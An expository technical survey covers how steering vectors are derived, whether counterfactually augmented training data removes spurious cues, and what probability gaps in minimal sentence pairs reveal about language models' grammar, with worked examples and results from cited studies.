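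Reversing half the pairs before the analysis solves this. The sentiment difference is then 2 in half the pairs and −2 in the others, so its average is zero and its variance is 4, which exceeds the variance of 1 for length. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses this procedure on about 4,000 pairs to find a vector that makes a model reason faster, then flips the component if it points from fast to slow. *Representation Engineering* (2023) likewise takes the first principal component of normalised differences and uses labels to set its sign. Setting the sign can only reverse a direction and can't turn a length vector into a sentiment vector, so it matters whether the order within pairs varied before the analysis.

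If the lengths differ by 3 instead of 1, length has a variance of 9 and the component follows length even after the reversal. Adding more pairs doesn't help, though it would shrink a random length difference in an average. Editing the texts can reduce the nuisance. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, replace names and order numbers in customer messages with placeholders before looking for a style direction. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* uses another 2,000 pairs to check that the component can tell reversed differences from unreversed ones. A length difference that favours neither side would fail this check, but one that always favours the fast answers would pass.

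Classifiers have a different weakness, because a small confound can dominate them if it varies little within each group. If the numbers in an activation are uncorrelated, a standard linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis) weights each number by its average difference between the groups divided by its variance within them. Suppose sentiment differs by 2 on average with a variance of 4, and length differs by 1 with a variance of 0.25. The classifier gives sentiment a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 4, so length counts eight times as much even though its average difference is half as large.

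A direction that classifies well may be a bad one for steering, as Schouten and Bloem explain. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and truth changes only the first, while the topic raises or lowers both equally. A classifier does best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels the topic. But adding its weights, (1, −1), to the activation would also change the second number, which truth does not affect.

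Im and Li compared the three approaches on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions, the same layer for all methods and the best of six strengths for each. Averaging their results over the behaviours gives these probabilities for the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Steering vector | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 71% | 23% |
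| First principal component of the differences | 53% | 42% |
| Classifier | 56% | 33% |

The average difference did best on all seven behaviours in both directions. For refusal, it gave a probability of 88 per cent when steering towards the behaviour and 23 per cent when steering away, while the principal component gave 64 and 63 per cent. The answer letters may explain the principal component's weak effect, because they are randomised in these data sets and their contribution changes sign from pair to pair. The "Yes" and "No" that split Nguyen and colleagues' differences into two clusters behave the same way. A principal component that captured the letter would raise the probability of the right answer on about half the questions and lower it on the others.

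The vectors also differed in length, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Im and Li gave the principal component a length of 1 and scaled the classifier's vector to the spread of the activations along it, but left the average difference at its natural length. They tried multipliers up to 3 for every vector. If the average difference was much longer than the others, some of its advantage came from shifting the activations further. Im and Li also didn't reverse half the pairs when defining the principal component, so these results are only weak evidence about the version that does.

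## Does training on minimally edited pairs stop a model from using spurious cues?

Training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) should make a classifier ignore any word that editors leave unchanged when they reverse a text's label. Experiments suggest that this partly works. But editors also keep many words that the classifier ought to use, and their habits create new spurious cues. Edited examples have therefore often been no more useful than the same number of new, unedited ones, and sometimes less useful.

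### The original experiments

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 65 cents per revision, which took about four or five minutes. Two people edited each film review, and the researchers picked one of the two versions at random. On average, both editors changed only about a quarter of the words that at least one of them changed, and the share was smaller in long reviews.

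The second task was natural language inference. Each example has a premise sentence, a hypothesis sentence and a label for how they relate: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (it conflicts with the premise) or neutral (it does neither). The originals came from SNLI, a large collection based on image captions. Workers rewrote each hypothesis once for each of the other two labels and did the same for each premise, which gave four edited examples per original. Other workers checked the labels.

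For sentiment, the researchers compared training on CAD with training on the same number of original reviews. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based on word counts (an SVM) and of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
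| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Without edited reviews in its training data, the SVM did no better than guessing on edited test reviews. Training with edited reviews raised its accuracy on them by 33 points and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 1.4 points. Part of the gain may come from learning how the editors write, since the same pool of editors produced the test reviews. BERT could tell original from edited reviews with 77.3 per cent accuracy.

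Tests on other kinds of text avoid this problem. Training on CAD instead of 3,400 original reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp. Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, gained 15.7 points on Amazon reviews. But these test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) balanced them, and the gain for naive Bayes on Amazon fell to 4.3 points. BERT still gained on all three, by 2.3 to 10.2 points.

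The inference data allow a more direct test for spurious cues. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to do the task, yet one trained on 8,300 original SNLI hypotheses labelled 60.2 per cent of the test set correctly. The figure fell to 44.0 per cent when the classifier was trained on 8,300 hypotheses from CAD, compared with 34.7 per cent for always giving the most common label. The edits had removed most, but not all, of the usable signal.

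BERT, which received both sentences, also improved on edited premises, with accuracy rising from 44.6 to 64.6 per cent. Its accuracy on the original SNLI test set fell from 77.8 to 73.5 per cent. Some loss is expected because that test set contains the same cues as the original training data.

### Evidence that editors change the right words

In their follow-up study, Kaushik and colleagues tried to explain why editing should help. They considered a causal feature, such as praise, and a spurious one, such as genre, which are correlated because of a common cause. If a linear classifier can measure praise perfectly, it gives genre no weight. But suppose it measures praise with random error of variance e. If every effect and every independent source of variation in their model has size 1, the best weights are

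weight on praise = 3 / (3 + 2e)

weight on genre = e / (3 + 2e)

With no measurement error, praise gets a weight of 1 and genre gets 0. With e = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The researchers argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of praise acts like measurement error. Editing removes the correlation between genre and the label, so genre gets no weight even if the classifier measures praise badly.

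This suggests that replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should push a classifier towards spurious cues and hurt it most on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there. For an SVM, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, even though a review contains far more unedited than edited words. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and by 13.6 points when the others were. The pattern did not appear when an attention-based network, rather than a person, chose the important words.

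Human edits also worked better than the automatic rewriting methods of the time. BERT reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on Amazon reviews with human edits, compared with 80.0 per cent with original reviews alone. When the researchers used four automatic methods to reverse the sentiment of reviews, its accuracy was lower than with original reviews alone, at between 61.8 and 78.4 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the words editors change matter for the label, but they don't show that the other words are irrelevant.

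### What happens when edits are incomplete

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips. The number then looks as irrelevant to the label as "horror" does in a film review.

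They study this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals its strength times y, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the verb has a strength of 0.6, the number 0.8 and a spurious cue 1. (Joshi and He assume that the squared strengths of the causal features add up to 1, as 0.36 and 0.64 do.) Fitting a linear classifier to unlimited original data by least squares gives each feature the weight

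weight = strength / (1 + sum of the squared strengths)

which here is the strength divided by 3.

Now suppose the training set also includes an edited copy of every example. In the copies, the label and both causal features switch sign on average, but the cue does not. The cue's average product with the label is +1 in the originals and −1 in the copies, so the two cancel. Its average products with the causal features also cancel. The cue therefore gets exactly zero weight, and the formula applies to the causal features alone. If editors change only the verb, the number cancels too, and only the verb keeps any weight.

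The last column of this table gives the accuracy on new data in which the cue has nothing to do with the label.

| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Verb and number edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% |
| Only the number edited | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 79% |
| Only the verb edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

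Editing both features works best. Editing only the stronger one is still better than no editing, but editing only the weaker one is worse. On data where the cue still predicts the label, the classifier that uses the cue would reach 92 per cent accuracy, while the one that ignores it would stay at 84.

How much do editors have to cover? Write a for the sum of the squared strengths of the edited features. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits do more harm than good if a is below about 0.767. They define error as the average squared gap between a classifier's output and that of the classifier trained on complete edits, using test data where the cue is unrelated to the label. In those data the verb and the number both depend on the label, so they are correlated. The proof in their appendix includes this correlation in one term but omits it from another. Restoring it gives

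error after incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2 × (1 + a))

The error without any edits is 1/6, and the error with edits equals it at a = 0.5. Comparing accuracies instead of squared gaps gives the same threshold. The correction matters for the third row of the table, where a is 0.64. By the published threshold, that edit should do harm, but it raises accuracy from 76 to 79 per cent. The paper's main conclusion, that editing too few of the causal features can be worse than editing none, doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

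### Training on one kind of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a baseline trained on the same number of unedited SNLI examples. They then tested each model on every type of edit. The figures are accuracies averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

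| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

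Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on the type of edit they were trained on, and usually did worse than the baseline on the others. The largest drop was on negation, where training on insertions lowered the score by 14 points. The negation test has only 80 examples, so that figure is imprecise, but training on insertions also lowered scores by 7 points on the 406 examples with a replaced word and by 8 points on the 206 with a changed number.

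Varying the random seed doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of training examples. Across five different subsets of the data, models trained on insertions still trailed the baseline by 9 points on negation and 4 on replaced words, but by only 1 on changed numbers. Models trained on word replacements now beat the baseline on all six types. The evidence of harm is therefore fairly good for insertions and weak for word replacements.

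The effect of the edits also depends on the amount of unedited training data. With 7,000 training examples, of which only a tenth were edits, insertions no longer harmed performance on negation, where both models scored 77.3 per cent. The many unedited examples presumably kept the model from ignoring features that the edits did not change.

The results were more favourable to editing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers replaced 683 of about 9,400 training questions with edited ones. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on types of edit the model had not seen, for example from 61.0 to 70.8 per cent on changed numbers. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words, from 65.8 to 63.2 per cent.

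Adding other types of edit one at a time to a training set of insertions, while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on MNLI, an inference collection drawn from ten other sources of text. But collecting more edits in the usual way did not seem to add much variety. CAD beat unedited SNLI data on MNLI with fewer than about 2,000 examples and fell behind with more. CAD was also less useful for a stronger model. BERT reached 60.2 per cent with CAD and 59.7 without, while RoBERTa reached 70.0 with and 73.8 without.

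### Cues that editing made worse

Contradictions in SNLI often contain a negation word, since negating a caption is an easy way to contradict it. An editor turning an entailment into a contradiction can do the same. Joshi and He counted the labels of examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Contradiction was already the most common label among the originals, and its share was higher in CAD, so the edits strengthened the cue they were supposed to remove.

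Training on CAD also amplified the negation cue, in the sense that the trained models relied on it more than models trained on unedited examples did. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, accuracy was 57.5 per cent after training on unedited examples and 49.6 per cent after training on CAD. On ordinary MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the figures were 63.3 and 55.7 per cent.

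The evidence on word overlap is weaker. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise, the SNLI label is usually entailment, and this tendency was stronger in CAD too. A model that relied on it would wrongly conclude from "the dog chased the cat" that the cat chased the dog. But on a challenge set for this mistake, models scored below 10 per cent with either kind of training data. Scores were already so low that the test could hardly show whether CAD had made the models worse.

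Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found the problem with negation. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 originals, on the originals plus 6,600 edited examples, and on 8,300 unedited SNLI examples. The model trained with the edited examples did worse on the "false is not true" test than either of the others, so adding the edits to the originals had made it less robust.

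### Is an edit worth more than a new example?

Huang and colleagues found that models trained on counterfactually augmented data did better on MNLI than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than models trained on the same total number of unedited examples (8,300). The edits therefore contain useful information, but no more than an equal number of new examples.

A lack of variety may be the reason. The 8,300 unedited examples contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, while CAD contained only 42,500. Minimal edits repeat most of the original, so each one adds less new language than a fresh example would.

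Edits can still be the better choice if they are cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, collected edited BoolQ questions and varied their assumed price. If an edit costs 0.6 times as much as a new question, the budget for 1,500 new questions instead buys about 2,140 questions in groups of one new question and three edits. Models trained on these groups were about 9 per cent more robust to small changes in a question and did about 4.5 per cent better on questions from another data set. When edits cost as much as new questions, group size made no difference on two of the three test sets.

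Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question and estimated that a new one usually costs about 60 cents. By those figures, editing costs about a third as much, but Joshi and He cite a study that found similar costs per example for the two methods. Khashabi and colleagues' edits, unlike Kaushik and colleagues', did not have to change the answer, and workers could use a trained model's confidence to check whether a question was still too easy for it. These differences may have led to more varied edits.

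### When do edits remove single-word cues?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. Even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They model the bias of data collection as a person who starts from balanced examples and, with probability r, rejects one in which a word occurs with the unexpected label. Among the examples with that word, the share with the expected label is then

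1 / (2 − r)

At r = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way only makes this share more precise.

In their analysis, which makes strong independence assumptions, the edited examples are balanced only if the originals were already balanced, if editing switches every word on or off, or if it changes the label exactly half the time, which is the only practical option.

The rule applies only to the edited examples on their own, so it doesn't conflict with CAD, where every edit changes the label. The table shows the share of positive labels after editing if 90 per cent of the original reviews with "amazing" are positive and the editors leave the word in place.

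| How often editing changes the label | Edited reviews | Originals and edited reviews together |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 70% |
| Always | 10% | 50% |

A researcher who trains on both versions should therefore always flip the label, and one who uses only the edited versions should flip it half the time. Neither approach balances the words editors add or remove. In Kaushik and colleagues' reviews, the words editors added most often when turning a negative review positive included "great", "good" and "best".

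Gardner and colleagues checked their rule on edits that experts had made for an earlier project. On BoolQ, the median rate of label changes across words was 43 per cent, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer more than chance would explain. On film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews on their own had about as many predictive words as the originals. They treat the rule as a guideline because human editors can't meet its assumptions. People choose which words to change because those words affect the label.

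### When researchers know the cue in advance

Researchers who know which cue is spurious can change the cue and keep the label, the reverse of what CAD editors do. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) apply this to clinical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. If every note existed in every caregiver's style, with its diagnosis unchanged, style would no longer predict the diagnosis.

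They prove that this works if the link between caregiver and diagnosis is the only thing that changes between hospitals and a note's medical content can be separated from its style. The best possible classifier for the balanced notes then has the same accuracy at every hospital, and no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy. They also prove that when the rewrites are imperfect, the guarantee loosens in proportion to their average distance from what the other caregivers would have written.

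A simpler alternative is to give more weight to the rare combinations of style and diagnosis. Suppose one caregiver wrote 45 of 50 notes on sick patients and 5 of 50 notes on healthy ones, and a second caregiver wrote the rest. Balancing the data gives each of the 90 common notes a weight of 0.56 and each of the 10 rare notes a weight of 5. The result is about as noisy as one from 36 equally weighted notes, because it depends so much on the 10 rare notes. Rewriting keeps the information in all 100 notes if the rewrites are good.

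Feder and colleagues used patients with similar medications and laboratory results to estimate how a note's numerical representation would differ if another caregiver had written it. On data from other hospitals, this raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 in detecting medical conditions. In a second experiment, they selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating, and had a language model rewrite each review in the style of matched ones. Accuracy in a test without that correlation rose from 64 to 75 per cent. Reweighting reached 68 per cent, and asking the language model for more examples lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. In simulations, reweighting outperformed the rewrites only when the rewrites were very poor.

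### Edits written by language models

Most of these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data. Language models have changed how researchers edit inputs more than how they test the results, because the models can now produce thousands of edits cheaply.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) aimed such edits at known cues. For example, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in examples labeled as contradictions. He used GPT-5-mini to edit the premise so that the label flipped, and left the hypothesis unchanged. In each pair, every phrase in the hypothesis therefore occurs once with each of two labels. He kept only the edits that passed checks by both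 GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

He used the pairs to fine-tune ELECTRA-Small, a classifier already trained on SNLI. It then labelled both members correctly in 81.0 per cent of test pairs, up from 63.5 per cent. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 89.4 to 84.1 per cent, but only to 88.4 per cent when half of the fine-tuning data in each pass was freshly sampled from SNLI. Mixing in unedited data also removed most of the harm in Joshi and He's larger experiment, so it seems a sensible precaution.

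The test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so part of the gain may come from patterns in GPT-5-mini's edits. In one edit, GPT-5-mini added "alone" to a premise to turn a neutral example into a contradiction. "Alone" was also among the ten words that Kaushik and colleagues' human editors most often added to premises for that purpose. Keeping the hypothesis the same within each pair guarantees that its words cancel, but edits to the premise can still introduce new cues.

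A test on edits from a different source gives better evidence. For example, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that adding model-written edits in several languages generally improved accuracy on counterfactuals written by people, on the SIB200 data set.

The quality of the edits matters for large models too. In *Macro* (2026), fine-tuning Gemma3-12B on edits from plain prompting lowered its accuracy on two classification data sets, by 0.8 and 2.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on edits from a model trained to write better ones raised accuracy on both. The tests used the original test sets, where spurious cues can still help a model, so they measure how useful the edits are in general, not whether the model had stopped relying on such cues.

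Some researchers allow larger edits to get more varied examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. In some settings, training on these rewrites produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human minimal edits, both for film reviews and for other kinds of text. *CoBA* (2025) goes further. It breaks a text into simple statements, changes some of them and has a language model write a new text from the result. It reports that accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but that examples made to correct one model's biases may not help another.

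## What does the probability gap between two sentences say about grammar?

If a language model gives "The author laughs" a higher probability than "The author laugh", it has probably learned something about agreement. That inference is safest when the two sentences express the same thing and the grammatical one would not be favoured for a simpler reason, such as containing more common words. Hu and colleagues developed a theory of the requirement that the sentences express the same thing. Other researchers have tested for simpler explanations using word-counting models, hand-written rules and very rare words.

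### Why the probability of one sentence is a poor guide

A grammatical sentence can be very improbable, as in Chomsky's famous 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". An ungrammatical sentence can also be relatively probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical because "are" should agree with "key". But the sentence is short, describes an everyday situation, and contains a mistake people often make when a plural noun comes just before the verb. It is almost certainly more likely to appear in a text than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole, so a model that predicts text well should give it the higher probability.

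Length and vocabulary matter too. Longer sentences and rarer words generally have lower probabilities, which has little to do with grammar.

### What cancels when the message is the same

Hu and colleagues imagine that a writer first chooses a message, m, with probability P(m), and then puts it into words. Usually the wording is correct, but with a small probability ε the writer makes an error, and there are K different errors to choose from, all equally likely. Each message has exactly one correct wording. (If two correct sentences describe the same event, they count as two messages.) Then

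P(correct sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second removes both P(m) and (1 − ε), so

log P(correct sentence) − log P(faulty sentence) ≈ log(K / ε)

If writers make an error in one sentence out of 100 and there are ten possible errors, K / ε is 1,000 and the gap is about 6.9 in natural logarithms. The gap is the same whether the message is likely or unlikely, so silly sentences can still make good pairs.

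If the messages differ, they no longer cancel:

gap ≈ log P(message of the correct sentence) − log P(message of the faulty sentence) + log(K / ε)

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 nevertheless gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

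The faulty sentence is one error away from "The moons emerge" but also one error away from "The moon emerges", so it gets some probability from both messages:

P(The moon emerge) ≈ (ε / K) × [P(one moon) + P(several moons)]

When K / ε is 1,000, this exceeds P(several moons) once the message about one moon is more than 999 times as likely as the other.

"The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by a single letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in the example. But the pair doesn't meet their definition, because the most likely message behind "The moon emerge" is about one moon. So a small edit doesn't guarantee that the messages match. The same problem affects "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model might assign a higher probability to the second because Cordelia is an uncommon name, even if it has learned how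 reflexive pronouns work.

The formula also treats all errors as equally likely, which they aren't. A common mistake would need a larger value than ε / K, which would shrink the gap. "The key to the cabinets are" breaks the same rule as "The key are", but people write it more often. The size of a gap depends partly on how unusual the mistake is, so a larger gap doesn't mean a more serious violation.

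### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Both probabilities in a pair contain P(m), so Hu and colleagues predicted that the two would be correlated across pairs. They tested this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on English pairs and with a Chinese model from each family on Chinese pairs. The log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were strongly correlated in every collection. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, which they measured with a separate model that represents sentences as vectors.

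This result fits the theory but would be likely even if the theory were false. The two sentences in a pair also share most of their words and are about equally long, which would make their probabilities rise and fall together even if the message played no role. Pairs that differ more in meaning probably also share fewer words.

The second prediction is that the difference between two sentences' log-probabilities correlates with the difference between people's ratings of them. Hu and colleagues assume that a person's rating of a sentence reflects how plausible the message is and how badly the wording expresses it. Subtracting one rating from the other should therefore cancel the plausibility, just as subtracting log-probabilities cancels P(m). The two differences were correlated, both for English sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and for Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. People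 had rated each sentence by itself on a scale from 1 to 7. In English, the correlation fell as the two sentences in a pair diverged in meaning, as predicted, but it showed no clear pattern in the much smaller Chinese set of 213 pairs.

The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not compared within their pairs. Suppose that K / ε is 1,000 and that the log-probabilities of messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Every grammatical sentence then has a log-probability 6.9 higher than its ungrammatical counterpart. But the log-probabilities of the messages of two randomly chosen sentences typically differ by about 14, so a grammatical sentence is more probable than a random ungrammatical one only 69 per cent of the time.

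That percentage is called the AUC, where 50 per cent means no separation and 100 per cent means perfect separation. Hu and colleagues tested raw log-probability and four versions that correct for length or word frequency, and found AUCs of at most 75 per cent on five English collections. When they compared sentences within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time.

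### Do people need a comparison sentence?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, argue that comparing the probabilities of two paired sentences is too lenient a test of models. People can judge a sentence without seeing a better or worse version of it. A sentence either breaks a rule or it doesn't, so if probability reflects a model's grammar, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

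They looked for the best possible cut-off in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Even chosen in hindsight, it classified only 55 to 61 per cent of sentences correctly, both on *BLiMP* and on a set of sentences that people had judged one at a time. Leivada and colleagues anticipate the reply that pairs are needed to control for word frequency and meaning, and answer that needing such a comparison already makes models different from people. They also suggest that models may give grammatical sentences higher probability merely because they are more common in the training text.

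Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts that a cut-off will classify sentences poorly. In the worked example, the imaginary model gets every pair right, yet even the best cut-off would classify only about 64 per cent of its sentences correctly, close to the figures that Leivada and colleagues found. A cut-off's poor performance therefore can't show that a model lacks grammar. Hu and colleagues also object to asking models directly whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the rules and still fail to answer.

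But this reply doesn't show that models can judge a sentence on its own, as people can. Wang and colleagues looked for such a judgement in the activations. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The classifier learned from pairs, but it can judge a new sentence without a second one to compare it with.

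It separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, as judged by people, better than probability did in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC was 83 per cent on Swedish and 65 per cent on Russian, compared with 66 and 47 per cent for average log-probability per token. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it measures something closer to grammar than to likelihood.

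In Wang and colleagues' Dutch results, the classifier did better than probability on single sentences (73 against 63 per cent), but probability did slightly better within pairs (86 against 84 per cent). This makes sense if the paired comparison already removes most of what makes raw probability misleading. So models seem to represent grammaticality separately from probability to some extent, though a classifier with an AUC of 65 or 73 per cent is far from reliable.

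### Solving pairs with simple rules

Even when two sentences convey the same message, a model can assign the grammatical one a higher probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tried to prevent this in *BLiMP* by pairing sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. They count length in entries from their own vocabulary of about 3,000, so "visit" and "drop by" are equally long. Differences in the actual number of words generally favour neither the grammatical nor the ungrammatical sentence, but they can still determine the result for individual pairs.

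Word frequency alone can still make the grammatical sentence more probable. In the pair "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", a model may assign the first a higher probability only because "disturbing" is the more common word.

To test how well a model could do using word sequences alone, Warstadt and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting sequences in a large body of text. It was right on 61.2 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. GPT-2 reached 81.5 per cent and individual people 88.6. The 5-gram model's accuracy ranged from 36.9 per cent on ellipsis to 79.5 per cent on irregular verb forms. Putting an adjective between two words that must agree, as in "that nice man", lowered its accuracy by 35 points, but the neural models' by only 3 to 5.

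But a rule can be simple without being local. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) examines the six *BLiMP* sets on subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. The rule "agree with the first noun" therefore solves all six without using sentence structure.

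They wrote simple rules like this for every set, using only word order or the presence of a particular word. The rules chose the right sentence in 84.35 per cent of *BLiMP* pairs, more than GPT-2 did, and got 14 of the 67 sets completely right. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, they reached 93.97 per cent. Always choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one Zorro set.

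This shows that one could pass much of *BLiMP* without knowing grammar, but not that language models pass it that way. The researchers could look at the test pairs while writing the rules, whereas a model has to learn its habits from ordinary text, which makes some habits more likely than others. In speech to children, for instance, "himself" nearly always follows "he" or a single male noun, so a very crude rule could be enough for a learner.

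Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained 5-gram models on such speech and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same text. A 5-gram model based on either words or parts of speech beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and on about a third of the BLiMP sets. This comparison is a good reason to distrust high scores from small models, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

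Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also doubt that the effect of implausible content always cancels within a pair, because it may interact with the grammatical error. They cite evidence that implausible content can affect people's choices even between paired sentences.

#### Testing for a preference with reversed pairs

Some *BLiMP* sets partly expose shortcuts because they test the same rule in opposite directions. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical, and replacing "what" with "that" makes it ungrammatical, since "find" then lacks an object. Adding an object after "find" makes "that" correct and "what" wrong. All the models Warstadt and colleagues tested did fairly well when the right answer was "that" and failed when it was "what".

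A general preference for "that" would produce this pattern. A model with only that preference would score 100 per cent on one kind of pair and zero on the other, for an average of 50. Testing only the first kind would suggest that the model had mastered the construction. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a rule from a single set of pairs.

#### Consistency across different words

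A model that follows a grammatical rule should also give similar scores to sentences with the same structure, whatever words they contain. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested this on 519 types of sentence from linguistics publications, each in eight versions with different words. They put people's ratings and the models' scores on a common scale and measured how much they varied within each group of eight. The average standard deviation was 0.288 for people's ratings, 0.451 for the most consistent neural model, and more than 0.5 for most of the others.

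This suggests that the choice of words affects the models' scores much more than people's. But these are scores for single sentences, and Hu and colleagues' theory predicts that such scores will vary with the message. Hu and colleagues also say this study's pairs are too loosely matched, so it may underestimate the models' grammatical ability.

### Are the pairs that models get wrong the ones a 5-gram model gets wrong?

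More recent experiments compare individual pairs instead of average scores. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) studied words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative word or a question to license them. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" isn't. The researchers made 12,866 pairs by taking real sentences in 33 languages from grammatically annotated collections and removing or replacing the licensing word. They tested 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with 5-gram models they trained themselves.

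The 5-gram models were right on 63.2 per cent of pairs, averaged over languages. The multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs that the 5-gram models solved and 87.7 per cent on the others. No other property that Güven and colleagues examined, including the distance between the two words, was as good at predicting where models went wrong. In every model family, the gap shrank as the models got larger:

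| Model | Pairs a 5-gram model solves | Pairs it doesn't solve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 points |
| Apertus-70B | 97.9% | 94.8% | 3.1 points |

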